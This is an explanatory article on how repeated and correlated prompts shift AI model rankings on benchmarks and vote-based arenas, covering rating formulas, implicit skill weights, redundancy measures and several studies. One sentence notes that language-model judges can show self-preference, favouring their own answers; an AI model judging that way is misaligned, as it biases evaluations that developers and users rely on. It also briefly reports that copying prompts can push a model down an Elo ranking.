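# Redundant and correlated evaluation prompts: how they distort model rankings, and how to measure how well a prompt separates models

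## How a set of prompts becomes a ranking

The simplest way to rank AI language models is to give them all the same questions, mark the answers, and order the models by a single score calculated from the marks. Each question or request is a prompt (called an item in the theory of human testing), and a fixed collection of prompts is a benchmark. Many collections contain redundant prompts, meaning prompts that test nearly the same thing. Since most rankings are some kind of average, redundancy gives some skills more influence over the ranking than anyone chose to give them. Researchers also try to measure how well a prompt tells models apart, which they call separability, and some use it to pick prompts for new benchmarks. Understanding either subject requires knowing how answers are turned into ranks.

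### From answers to a table of scores

To rank models, an evaluator usually collects each model's response to each prompt, scores every response, combines each model's scores (usually by averaging), and compares the models by their combined scores. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure and tests it on four well-known benchmarks.

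Scoring is the step that varies most between benchmarks. An answer key is enough for questions with one right answer, and code can be tested by running it. Open-ended answers need a judge, either a person or another language model, to mark one answer against a list of criteria or pick the better of two. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, published by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines nine evaluations that together use nearly all of these methods, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In one, a language model checks whether a free-form answer matches the reference answer; in another, a test suite determines whether the model's work in a computer terminal passes; in a third, judges compare two models' business reports side by side. Judges also introduce errors. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp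 and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge and warned that their results could suffer from self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers.

Whatever the method, the results fit into a table called the score matrix, with one row per prompt and one column per model. A prompt's row is called its performance vector. If models A and C solve a problem and model B fails, the performance vector is (1, 0, 1). A model's benchmark score is the average of its column. A prompt that every model solves adds the same amount to every average, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

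Two imaginary models, X and Y, will serve as an example. The benchmark has twelve prompts, four for each of three skills.

| Skill | Prompts | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 90% | 60% |
| Coding | 4 | 50% | 70% |
| Writing | 4 | 50% | 70% |
| Average over all 12 | | 63.3% | 66.7% |

The percentages are each model's chance of solving any one prompt of that kind, since no model can solve 90% of four prompts. The averages are what the models would score over many repetitions, so luck doesn't affect the comparison. Y ranks first by 3.3 points.

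### Ratings from votes

A fixed benchmark's questions can leak into the models' training data, and many useful requests have no single correct answer to grade against. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, instead relies on visitors for both prompts and judgments, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena; Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes in total.

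In such an arena the score matrix is almost empty, because each prompt normally goes to only two models. The vote records only which of them did better. A simple win rate would overrate a model that happened to meet weak opponents, so a rating system corrects for the strength of the opponents.

The Elo system, which comes from chess, does this one game at a time. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (result − expected result), where K is a constant and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's. If K is 20, a player gains 10 points for beating an equal opponent and about 18 for beating one rated 400 points higher. Because the rating changes after every game, recent games count for more and the order of the games matters. That suits human players, whose strength changes. Many of the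 models in the arena are fixed versions, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, and for them the extra movement is noise.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses all the votes at once. It gives each model a coefficient and sets the probability that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two coefficients. Equal coefficients mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). Chiang and colleagues say the reason was better statistical estimation. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and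 Patil, 2024) explains that if the models have true strengths, the Bradley-Terry fit converges on them as votes accumulate, while Elo's game-by-game updates do not. Arena multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, a change it describes as purely cosmetic.

Neither formula contains a term for the prompt, so a vote on an arithmetic problem enters the calculation in the same way as a vote on a request for a sonnet. As Liu and colleagues put it, Elo ratings reflect performance on average, over whatever prompts the visitors sent.

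The example of X and Y shows how close this is to ordinary averaging. Suppose voters prefer a successful answer to a failed one and toss a coin when both models succeed or both fail. X's share of the votes on any skill is then one half plus half of X's success rate minus Y's, or 65% on arithmetic and 40% each on coding and writing. If visitors ask for the three skills equally often, X wins 48.3% of all votes, and Y leads by about 12 points on the chess scale. The benchmark and the arena rank the two models in the same order because they use the same mix of prompts.

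### Equal counting is a choice of weights

Counting every prompt equally seems neutral, and it does treat the prompts alike. It does not treat the skills alike. On the twelve-prompt benchmark a model's score is

score = (4/12) × arithmetic + (4/12) × coding + (4/12) × writing,

and each fraction is simply the number of prompts for the skill divided by the total. That fraction is the skill's implicit weight. The three skills weigh the same here only because the imaginary designer wrote four prompts for each.

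Benchmark designers seldom achieve such balance, and averaging in stages changes the weights without removing them. The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for freely downloadable models, took the plain mean of six benchmark scores. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that *GSM8K*, a set of school mathematics problems, had 1,319 questions and *MMLU*, a broad multiple-choice exam, had 14,042. Because the two benchmarks counted equally, one *GSM8K* question affected the final score more than ten times as much as one *MMLU* question.

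Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand and publishes them, so readers can dispute its choices. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each get a quarter of the weight. Within these categories, a factual test of 3,000 questions carries 15% of the index and a coding test of 66 terminal tasks carries 10%. If the firm had pooled the prompts from all nine evaluations and counted each prompt equally, the factual test would have made up 58% of the score and the terminal tasks a little over 1%.

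Visitors to an open arena unknowingly set how much each kind of task counts in the overall ranking through the prompts they submit. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* shows that in mid-2025 coding accounted for 25.8% of new prompts, creative writing for 11.7% and mathematics for 6.9%, with some prompts in more than one category. Coding therefore had nearly four times the weight of mathematics. These proportions can change suddenly. In May 2026 the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that the prompts in these votes lean towards coding, instruction following, and longer and harder requests. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), describes a reweighting that corrects for how often each pair of models meets, so that the scores stay unbiased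 however the site chooses the pairs. The reweighting does not adjust the mix of prompts.

### The target distribution

The right weights depend on what the ranking is for. A ranking's target distribution is the mix of tasks its makers want it to represent, and two applications of the same benchmark can have quite different targets. Ailem and colleagues observe that equal weights make sense if the prompts are a representative sample from that mix, but that hardly anyone has defined the mix for language models.

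A bookkeeper might spend half the day on arithmetic and divide the rest between coding and writing. X scores 70% and Y 65% for this user, so X is the better model for them. The models have not changed, and the twelve-prompt average was correct for a user who needs the three skills equally. Similarly, if half of an arena's visitors asked only for arithmetic and the rest split their requests between coding and writing, X would win 52.5% of the votes and rank first.

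More questions of the same kinds would not show which model suits the bookkeeper. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The distinction affects how much uncertainty to attach to a score. But that wider universe has the same mix of question types as the original set, so if the mix is wrong for the user, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on that mix.

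A few rankings state their target. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for professions such as law or finance, each weighting capabilities by how often they appear in that field's real tasks. In the finance and accounting index, multi-step office work gets 30% of the weight and business knowledge gets 25%. In 2026, Arena judged that a single global leaderboard for web development had become "less sufficient" and added separate tables for seven kinds of request, from marketing sites to games.

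The evidence is mixed on how much the choice of target matters in practice. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use software tools on financial tasks, averages nine measures. A language-model judge scores six of them, so its scores carry two thirds of the weight. When the paper recalculated the ranking with half the weight on the judged measures and half on the computed ones, the top five models stayed the top five, and only about one pair of models in eighty changed places. Models that do well on one measure often do well on the others, and the weights then matter little.

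They matter more when models have different profiles. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared openly available models by subject and found that 29.5% of model pairs swap order between questions on science and those on art and sports. Some of those swaps must be chance, since two models of nearly equal strength easily trade places on any two sets of prompts. But whatever the cause of a swap, the pair's order in a ranking that combines both subjects depends on how much weight each subject gets.

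In the most direct experiment, Ailem and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of prompt weights and recalculated the rankings each time. On *ANLI*, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the two leading models swapped places in about half the draws. On a news summarisation benchmark, there were almost no reversals. But the draws varied each prompt's weight separately, and across hundreds of prompts these variations largely cancel out within a skill. The *ANLI* result therefore mainly shows that the two leaders were very close, and is weaker evidence of what happens when a whole skill gains weight.

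Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, tried to separate the effect of close scores from the effect of how tasks are weighted. *SWE-bench Verified* consists of 500 programming tasks from several open-source projects, some of which supply many more tasks than others. Two leading systems solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the tasks, a difference of two tasks. Those scores count every task equally, so Huang also compared all 45 pairs among the top ten systems with every project weighted equally. In 39 pairs the difference was too small or too uncertain to determine which system was better, in five the leader stayed ahead, and in one the conclusion depended on the weighting. On this benchmark, at least, noise made the order of two systems unclear far more often than the choice of weights did.

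Weights also matter when they don't change the current ranking, because developers work on what the score counts. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a benchmark as an incentive scheme and object that plain averaging treats all prompts as equally valuable. For a single prompt, their best weight is w × x / (x + r × s), where w is the social value of doing better on it, x is how easily developers can improve, s is the noise in the result and r is the developers' dislike of risk. With no noise, the weight equals the social value, and when r × s is as large as x, it falls to half that. Under this model, equal weights are best only if the formula happens to give every prompt the same weight.

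Y's lead over X therefore holds for a mix of one third arithmetic, one third coding and one third writing. Adding prompts can change that mix without anyone announcing a new target. What happens to the ranking if the added prompts merely repeat the existing arithmetic ones? And how can an evaluator tell from the score matrix which prompts give information about the difference between two models?

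## What makes two prompts redundant

Suppose someone adds four arithmetic prompts to the twelve-prompt benchmark. They might be copies of the old prompts, the old prompts with new numbers, or new problems that exactly the same models get wrong. Each kind of addition repeats something, but detecting each kind requires a different tool, and the tools often give conflicting results.

A computer finds exact copies of a prompt by comparing texts character by character, or by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text. Both methods miss near-duplicates, which differ by a few words or numbers, because even one changed letter prevents a match. To find near-duplicates, evaluators count the fragments of text that two prompts share. One common measure is the number of pairs of neighbouring words that appear in both prompts, divided by the number that appear in either.

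Counting shared words fails when one prompt is a complete rephrasing of another. To measure semantic similarity, which is similarity of content regardless of wording, evaluators use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle grows. The evaluator has to choose the score above which two prompts count as the same.

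These methods need only the text, so they can run before any model has answered. Behavioural redundancy depends on the results. Two prompts have it if the same models succeed and fail on both, however different the texts. An evaluator can detect it by calculating the correlation between the prompts' performance vectors in the score matrix. The correlation is 1 if the results always match, 0 if one result doesn't help predict the other, and −1 if they are always opposite. It is undefined for a prompt that every model solves, because that prompt's scores never vary.

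### A test with paraphrases and decoys

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) built RedundantQA to compare such measures in *The Flaw of Averages*. The dataset contains sets of multiple-choice questions on biology, economics, history and popular culture. Each set has a reference question, two "true-similar" questions that ask for the same fact in other words, and two "false-similar" questions that reuse the reference question's wording but have a different answer. The researchers wrote example sets by hand, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generate 100 more for each subject, and kept 255 sets after an automatic check and a human review.

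One reference question is "What process converts glucose into energy in cells?" A true-similar question paraphrases it, asking which process produces ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, from sugar molecules. A decoy asks what process stores glucose in cells. The reference shares no pairs of neighbouring words with the paraphrase, so their similarity score is 0. It shares two with the decoy, out of ten distinct pairs across both questions, for a score of 0.2. The word-pair measure therefore wrongly ranks the decoy as more similar to the reference than the paraphrase is.

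The same thing happened across the whole set. A good measure would match many of the paraphrases and few of the decoys.

| Measure | What it compares | Paraphrases matched | Decoys matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | Neighbouring words in common | 4.5% | 53.7% |
| BERTScore | Individual words, allowing for context | 12.4% | 60.3% |
| MiniLM embedding | Meaning of the whole question | 54.1% | 21.1% |
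| gte-Qwen2 embedding | Meaning of the whole question | 26.9% | 33.5% |
| Correlation, Llama models only | Models' confidence in the right option | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Correlation, all models | Models' confidence in the right option | 47.5% | 1.7% |
| Predictive similarity | One model's predicted answers | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The choice of embedding model mattered a lot. MiniLM matched twice as many paraphrases as gte-Qwen2, a much larger model. Correlation almost never matched a decoy, but it missed more than half of the paraphrases even with all the models. It matched only 13.5% of paraphrases in economics, compared with 59.7% in popular culture.

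The best measure was one that Uzunoğlu and colleagues designed themselves. Predictive similarity takes the probabilities that one model assigns to the possible words of the answer, p for one question and q for the other, and calculates

similarity = exp(−(D(p, q) + D(q, p)) / 2m).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and m is the typical divergence in the benchmark, which sets the scale. Identical predictions give a similarity of 1. The test probably makes this measure look better than it is. The paraphrases were built to have the same correct answer as the reference and the decoys to have a different one, so comparing predicted answers is close to comparing the answer key. Two unrelated questions about George Washington could also look similar if they had the same answer.

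The jump from 9.1% to 47.5% for correlation shows how much the result depends on which models an evaluator includes. The full set had 36 models from five families, while the smaller set had only Llama models. Models from one family tend to have similar strengths, which leaves fewer differences for a correlation to detect. Having more models also makes a correlation less noisy, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

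Predictive similarity depends on the model too. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated it separately for models of the same family, the models' lists of which questions were alike had an average rank correlation of 0.58. The correlation was 0.73 on *GPQA*, a set of hard science questions, but only 0.24 on *StrategyQA*, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

Similar model results on two prompts are also a poor sign that the prompts share a subject. The same study used each measure to sort the RedundantQA questions into groups, then scored how well the groups matched the four subjects, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. MiniLM scored 55.8 and correlation across all models scored 6.1. Checking whether a benchmark has too much biology therefore requires a measure of meaning, while checking whether two prompts give the same information about the models requires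 the models' results.

### Lockers, pesos and a history test

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of measure in EssenceBench, a method for shrinking benchmarks. It defines text redundancy as the similarity between two prompts' embeddings, and ranking redundancy as the correlation between models' results on the two prompts. EssenceBench goes through a benchmark in its original order and drops any prompt whose text or ranking redundancy with an earlier prompt exceeds a threshold.

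That rule can drop a prompt that resembles nothing left in the benchmark. If B resembles A, and C resembles B but not A, the rule drops both B and C. The thresholds are also a matter of judgment. Many questions in *MMLU*, a broad multiple-choice exam, resemble one another because the exam follows a school curriculum, so Wang and colleagues loosened the thresholds for it to avoid removing too many.

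Their example of high text redundancy is a pair of problems about three lockers. In both, Zack's locker is half as big as Timothy's and Peter's is a quarter as big as Zack's. One problem gives Timothy's locker as 24 cubic inches and asks for Peter's, so the solver halves 24 and takes a quarter of the result to get 3. The other gives Peter's as 5 cubic inches and asks for Timothy's, so the solver must work backwards, multiplying by 4 and then by 2 to get 40. The wording and the relationships are nearly the same, but a model that applies the fractions in the order they appear will solve the first problem and fail the second. The problems are therefore duplicates only if none of the models being ranked make that mistake.

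Models do not always perform equally well on near-duplicate prompts. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. The models it tested did worse when only the numbers changed.

The example of high ranking redundancy pairs two problems with quite different stories. In one, Axel has 50 silver and 80 gold pesos, Anna has twice as much silver and 40 more gold, and the question is how many pesos they have together. In the other, Amy takes a history test with three types of question, gets a different percentage right on each, and earns five points instead of one for each long answer. Wang and colleagues explain the similar results by saying that both problems need several steps of proportional reasoning. That is only loosely true, since the first needs a doubling and some additions, while the second needs percentages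 and weights. A simpler explanation is that both are multi-step problems that capable models solve and weaker ones don't.

### What remains once ability is fixed

Strong models pass most prompts and weak models fail many of them, so most pairs of prompts correlate even if they have nothing in common except that ability helps with both.

Results on two unrelated prompts can be correlated just because some models are stronger than others. Suppose half the models are strong and solve any prompt 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and solve any prompt 30% of the time. Within each half, success on one prompt doesn't predict success on the other, so a strong model solves both 81% of the time and a weak one 9%, an average of 45%. If success on the two prompts were independent across the whole group, the average would be 60% × 60%, or 36%. The 9-point difference gives a correlation of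 0.375. With the same prompts, the correlation would be 0.64 if the weak models solved only 10% of prompts, and 0 if all the models were equally able.

In test theory, two items are locally independent if their scores are uncorrelated among test-takers of the same ability. Any correlation that remains among those test-takers is called local dependence. The psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed the standard measure of it, Q3, in *Effects of Local Item Dependence on the Fit and Equating Performance of the Three-Parameter Logistic Model* (1984). Q3 can also be applied to AI models.

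An evaluator begins by fitting a curve to each prompt that gives the chance of success at each level of ability. Yen's curve is

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b))),

where θ is ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, a is how steeply success rises with ability, and c is the chance of success for a very weak test-taker, usually by guessing. The same fitting procedure estimates each model's θ from all of its results. The evaluator then subtracts the expected result from the actual one. A model with a 90% chance that fails gets a residual of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and one with a 30% chance that succeeds gets 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. Q3 for two prompts is the correlation between their residuals over all the models.

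For the unrelated prompts in the example, Q3 would be 0, because subtracting the expected results removes the entire correlation of 0.375. If two other prompts depend on the same trick, strong models might solve both 87% of the time instead of 81%, and weak models 20% instead of 9%, even though each prompt is exactly as hard as before. The ordinary correlation then rises to 0.73, and Q3 is 0.57. Most of the similarity between these two prompts comes from the trick and would remain if the models were equally able.

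These figures assume that the evaluator knows the true abilities. In practice, a model's results on the two prompts also help to determine its estimated ability, which pushes Q3 slightly below zero when there is no dependence. Yen later gave the expected value as about −1 / (n − 1) for a test of n items, or −0.09 for a twelve-prompt benchmark. Many testers treat values above 0.2 as a warning sign, but this convention would work poorly for a small group of models. With 36 models, about one unrelated pair in forty would have a correlation above 0.33 by chance. A benchmark as large as *GSM8K* has roughly 869,000 pairs of prompts, so more than 20,000 pairs would exceed 0.33 by chance.

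A high Q3 doesn't prove that two prompts are copies, either. Model X from the earlier example is better at arithmetic than its overall level suggests, and Y is worse. On every arithmetic prompt, X's residual will therefore tend to be positive and Y's negative, so any two arithmetic prompts will show some local dependence. An evaluator who wants arithmetic to count for a third of the score has no reason to delete them. Q3 can also be low despite repetition, if there is a lot of it. If ten of the twelve prompts were arithmetic, the estimated ability would be mostly arithmetic ability, and holding it constant would remove much of the correlation that the repetition caused.

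Sometimes a test designer knows in advance which items belong together, such as five questions about one reading passage. A student who misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong. In *Item Clusters and Computerized Adaptive Testing* (1987), Wainer and Kiely proposed treating such a group as a unit, which they called a testlet. The five questions can be scored as a single item worth zero to five points, so the analysis doesn't have to assume that the five answers are independent. Later models keep the questions separate and add a term for how well each test-taker does on that testlet.

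One programming task set in Python, Java and Rust is a natural testlet. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano et al., 2022) created many such groups by translating the Python problems of two benchmarks into 18 other languages. The three versions require the same algorithm in different syntax. Models that write all three languages fluently will pass every version if they find the algorithm and fail every version if they don't, so two of the versions add almost nothing. Among models that know Python well and Rust badly, the Rust version gives information that the others don't. The text of the prompts is equally similar in both cases, and the same three prompts could be redundant for this year's models after being useful for an earlier generation.

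### Where repeated prompts come from

Templates and translations are easy ways to make a benchmark bigger, and they produce related prompts by design. This is fine for testing how consistently a model answers, but it becomes a problem when the benchmark counts every variant as a separate prompt in the average.

Designers also build benchmarks out of older ones. *BIG-Bench Hard* consists of 23 tasks from the larger *BIG-Bench*, and the image benchmark *MMStar* includes questions from *MathVista*. A ranking that averages a benchmark with the one it came from counts the shared questions twice, and checking each benchmark separately for duplicates won't reveal the overlap.

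In arenas, prompts repeat because different visitors have the same idea. Chatbot Arena removes duplicates from its data before releasing it publicly, so Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, instead used 197,217 single-turn conversations that the arena had sent to models from Cohere, where several of them work, between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the data by 20.14% on average and by 26.5% in March 2025. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December reappeared word for word, and 9% did when counting near-duplicates (prompts with an embedding similarity above 0.95).

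*Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which the arena's operators published in April 2025, covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It finds that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any prompt from an earlier day. The remaining quarter is not directly comparable to the 9% that Singh and colleagues found. They compared one month with the next, while the operators compared each day with all earlier days and counted a similarity of 0.7 as a duplicate. The two studies also used different embedding models, so their similarity scores are not on the same scale.

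Greetings such as "hi", in various languages, made up 2.1% of Arena's data. Many other repeats came from users who each sent the same prompt several times in a day to compare models. Others are questions known to trip models up, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". These become more common when a new model comes out. In the week of August 8, 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the share of fresh prompts dropped sharply and versions of the strawberry question were among the most common prompts. A new model may therefore get unusually many of its first votes on letter-counting questions.

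Behavioural redundancy is much harder to measure in an arena, because the score matrix is almost empty. Almost none of the 128,287 prompts in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* dataset went to a second pair of models, so redundancy has to be judged from the text of the prompts.

Chatbot Arena introduced its first rule against repeated prompts in May 2024. It applied to the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 in all and mostly greetings (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*). Arena kept at most 25 occurrences of each, which removed 8.6% of the votes. In July 2025 it widened the rule to the most common 0.5% of prompts, and the filter now discards about 10% of votes. Arena extended the filter to its text-to-image and video rankings in January 2026, and its changelog up to late October 2026 lists no newer rule.

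The current rule hashes prompts and limits only the most frequent ones. It works well for "hello", which thousands of people type identically. But if two visitors ask about the letters in "strawberry" in different words, their prompts have different hashes, so the rule counts them as separate prompts.

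## How repeated prompts change the order of models

Adding arithmetic prompts to the twelve-prompt benchmark raises the implicit weight of arithmetic, which can be enough to put X ahead of Y. A model's benchmark score is the sum of its skill scores, each multiplied by that skill's weight, so the gap between two models is

gap = sum over all skills of (weight × gap on that skill).

X leads Y by 30 points on arithmetic and trails by 20 on both coding and writing. If arithmetic has weight w, the other two skills share the remaining 1 − w, and X's lead is

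30w − 20(1 − w) = 50w − 20.

When w is one third, this gives −3.3, which is Y's lead on the original benchmark. The models tie when w is 0.4, and X leads when w is higher.

| Arithmetic prompts | All prompts | Weight of arithmetic | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 33.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 13 | 38.5% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| 6 | 14 | 42.9% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| 8 | 16 | 50.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% |

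One extra arithmetic prompt leaves Y just ahead, and a second reverses the order. With four extra prompts, the scores are exactly what they would be if the prompts were weighted for the bookkeeper who spends half the day on arithmetic, although nobody chose that weighting.

On the original twelve prompts, Y solves 8 on average and X solves 7.6. Each extra arithmetic prompt adds 0.3 more to X's average total than to Y's, so two extra prompts are enough to close the gap of 0.4 and put X ahead. The same calculation applies to large benchmarks. The two *SWE-bench Verified* systems that scored 79.2% and 78.8% differed by two tasks out of 500. If the lower-scoring system were 20 percentage points better on some kind of task, ten extra tasks of that kind would bring it level on average, and an eleventh would put it ahead.

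Copies of a prompt that both models solve equally often shrink the gap between their scores but can't change the order. For example, twelve extra prompts that X and Y always solve would cut Y's lead in half.

### Only models with different strengths can swap

Repetition can reverse the order of two models only if each is better than the other at some skill. If one model leads on every skill, it stays ahead under any weights, because every term in the sum is in its favour. Huang measures how much reweighting a lead can withstand with the sign-flip radius, the smallest total change in weights that eliminates the lead. The radius is infinite for a model that leads on every skill. For Y it is 0.133, because 6.7 percentage points of weight must move from coding and writing to arithmetic, and the total counts both the decrease and the increase. The radius does not measure how likely such a change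 is.

X and Y have more lopsided profiles than most real pairs. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared pairs of openly available models whose overall English scores were within 5 points of each other. The median gap was 1.24 points overall and 4.70 points on individual subjects, regardless of which model led. For X and Y, these figures are 3.3 and 23.3. Real models with close scores still differ by subject, but those differences are smaller relative to the overall gap than in the example, so reversing the order of a typical pair probably takes a larger shift in weights.

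An average conceals these differences. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose reporting a second number beside it, the Harmony index, which describes how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. They sort the prompts into k groups, usually by predictive similarity, and give each group a share p of the model's performance:

p is proportional to w × exp(−((s − m) / b)²).

Here w is the group's share of the prompts, s is the model's score on the group, m is the model's overall score, and b is a scale that depends on how much the group scores vary and is at least 2 percentage points. Groups whose scores are far from the overall score get a small p. Harmony is the entropy of the p values, −Σ p log p, divided by log k. It is 1 when all groups have the same p and 0 when one group has a p of 1.

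A model that scored the same on arithmetic, coding and writing would have a Harmony of 1 on the twelve-prompt benchmark. X has a Harmony of 0.63, because its 90% on arithmetic is so far from its average that coding and writing get nearly all the weight in the index. Y has the same Harmony, although its skill scores differ by only 10 points, compared with 40 for X, because the index depends more on the pattern of the differences than on their size.

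Harmony can also mislead when there are so few groups. After four extra arithmetic prompts, X's average is 70%, halfway between its 90% and its two scores of 50%. All three groups are equally far from the average, so X's Harmony jumps to 0.95, even though the repeated prompts have changed the ranking. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use up to 20 groups and average the index over 36 models, which should make such coincidences rarer. But Harmony is calculated for one model at a time, while a reversal depends on the differences between two models. If two models are both 30 points better at arithmetic than at everything else, both can have low Harmony, but extra arithmetic prompts will never reverse their order. A low value is therefore a reason to check the scores for each skill, which show whether two models can swap places.

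Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the index on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks by deleting prompts that were too similar to others. The models' accuracy stayed stable on *BoolQ*, a set of yes-or-no questions with high Harmony, but changed substantially on *PubMedQA*, a medical benchmark with low Harmony. The researchers deleted between 5% and 50% of the prompts, with more deleted where Harmony was lower, which may explain part of this difference. Accuracy can also change without affecting the order of the models if all their scores shift together.

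### The same effect in votes

Repetition works the same way in an arena. Suppose voters prefer X in 70% of arithmetic comparisons and in 40% of all others, and every prompt attracts the same number of votes. If a third of the prompts are arithmetic, X wins 70% × 1/3 + 40% × 2/3 = 50% of the votes, and the models have equal ratings. Six more arithmetic prompts make it 10 out of 18, and X then wins 56.7%. On the chess scale, the gap is

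400 × log₁₀(0.567 / 0.433) ≈ 47 points.

The extra prompts do not change voters' opinions of the two models. Both before and after they are added, X is 147 points ahead on arithmetic and 70 points behind on everything else. Separate rankings for each skill would therefore stay the same, and only the combined ranking would change. An attacker could exploit this. Liu and colleagues pushed a top model down an Elo ranking by adding copies of prompts on which it did badly.

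Ordinary duplicates can have little effect on rankings. *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), from LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, examined why Meta's Llama 3 70B had risen to the top of the English ranking. About 9% of the prompts in its contests with five other leading models were duplicates. Removing them changed Llama's win rate against each opponent by between 0.01 and 1.4 percentage points, with the largest change against the opponent with the fewest votes. Llama's win rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 50.06% to 49.48%, which made Gemini the nominal winner, but with about 1,400 votes the margin of error was 2.6 points either way.

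The weight formula helps explain why removing the duplicates had so little effect. If Llama had won 60% of the duplicates and 49% of everything else, removing the duplicates, which made up 9% of the total, would have lowered its overall win rate by only one percentage point, or about 7 rating points. A small share of repeats matters only if the models are nearly tied or the repeats heavily favour one of them.

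The kind of prompt mattered much more. LMSYS found that Llama won around 60% of contests on open-ended creative requests, while its win rate against the top three models fell from about 50% to about 40% as prompts became harder. Li and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama 3 70B in the separate ranking for hard prompts that the arena introduced in May 2024. The smaller Llama 3 8B roughly matched an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall but fell well behind it on hard ones. A large number of easy creative requests would therefore have helped Llama even if no two had the same wording.

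### The first demonstration on real benchmarks

Ailem and colleagues at Microsoft describe their 2024 study as the first to look for this kind of bias in the results of many models on major benchmarks. They used about 1,000 to 1,200 prompts from each of four benchmarks: *ANLI*, *HellaSwag*, *CommonsenseQA* and *CNN/Daily Mail*. On *HellaSwag*, models choose the most likely continuation of an event, and on *CommonsenseQA* they answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On *CNN/Daily Mail*, they summarise news stories and are scored with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. The number of models ranged from 8 on *CNN/Daily Mail* to 14 on *CommonsenseQA*. The models included versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which newer models have since replaced.

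The study first tested whether the prompts' performance vectors were more similar than chance would explain. A permutation test checks this by shuffling each model's results among the prompts many times. Each model keeps its average, but its success on a prompt is no longer related to the other models' success on it. If the prompts in the real table are more similar than those in nearly all the shuffled tables, the similarity is unlikely to be due to chance.

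On all three question-answering benchmarks, the overall distribution of similarities between prompts differed clearly from the shuffled version. More specific comparisons gave mixed results. On *HellaSwag*, for instance, the 95th percentile of similarity was no higher than in the shuffled tables. Comparing the average Hamming similarity (the share of models with the same result on two prompts) could not have revealed a difference, because that average depends only on how many prompts each model solves, which the shuffling leaves unchanged.

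Significant results from this test are also hard to interpret. Shuffling erases differences in difficulty between prompts, so a real table with some very easy and some very hard prompts will look unusual even if no two prompts rely on the same skill. A significant result therefore shows that the prompts aren't interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence that they are redundant.

Ailem and colleagues then grouped the prompts by their performance vectors and rated the groups with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are compact and well separated. The score was 0.52 to 0.61 on the three question-answering benchmarks, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 after shuffling. On the news summaries it was 0.25, barely above the shuffled value of 0.21.

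They used the groups to recalculate the rankings in three ways. The first kept only the most central prompt of each group. The other two kept every prompt, but one gave more weight to prompts far from the centre of their group and the other to prompts near it. Some models moved by as many as five places.

Only the version with one prompt per group corrects the imbalance between groups. In the other two, each group's total weight is still proportional to its number of prompts, so a skill with too many prompts still has too much influence on the ranking. But keeping one prompt per group leaves only as many prompts as there are groups, and a ranking based on few prompts is noisy. The changes of five places show that rankings depend on the weights, but not how much of the movement came from removing redundancy.

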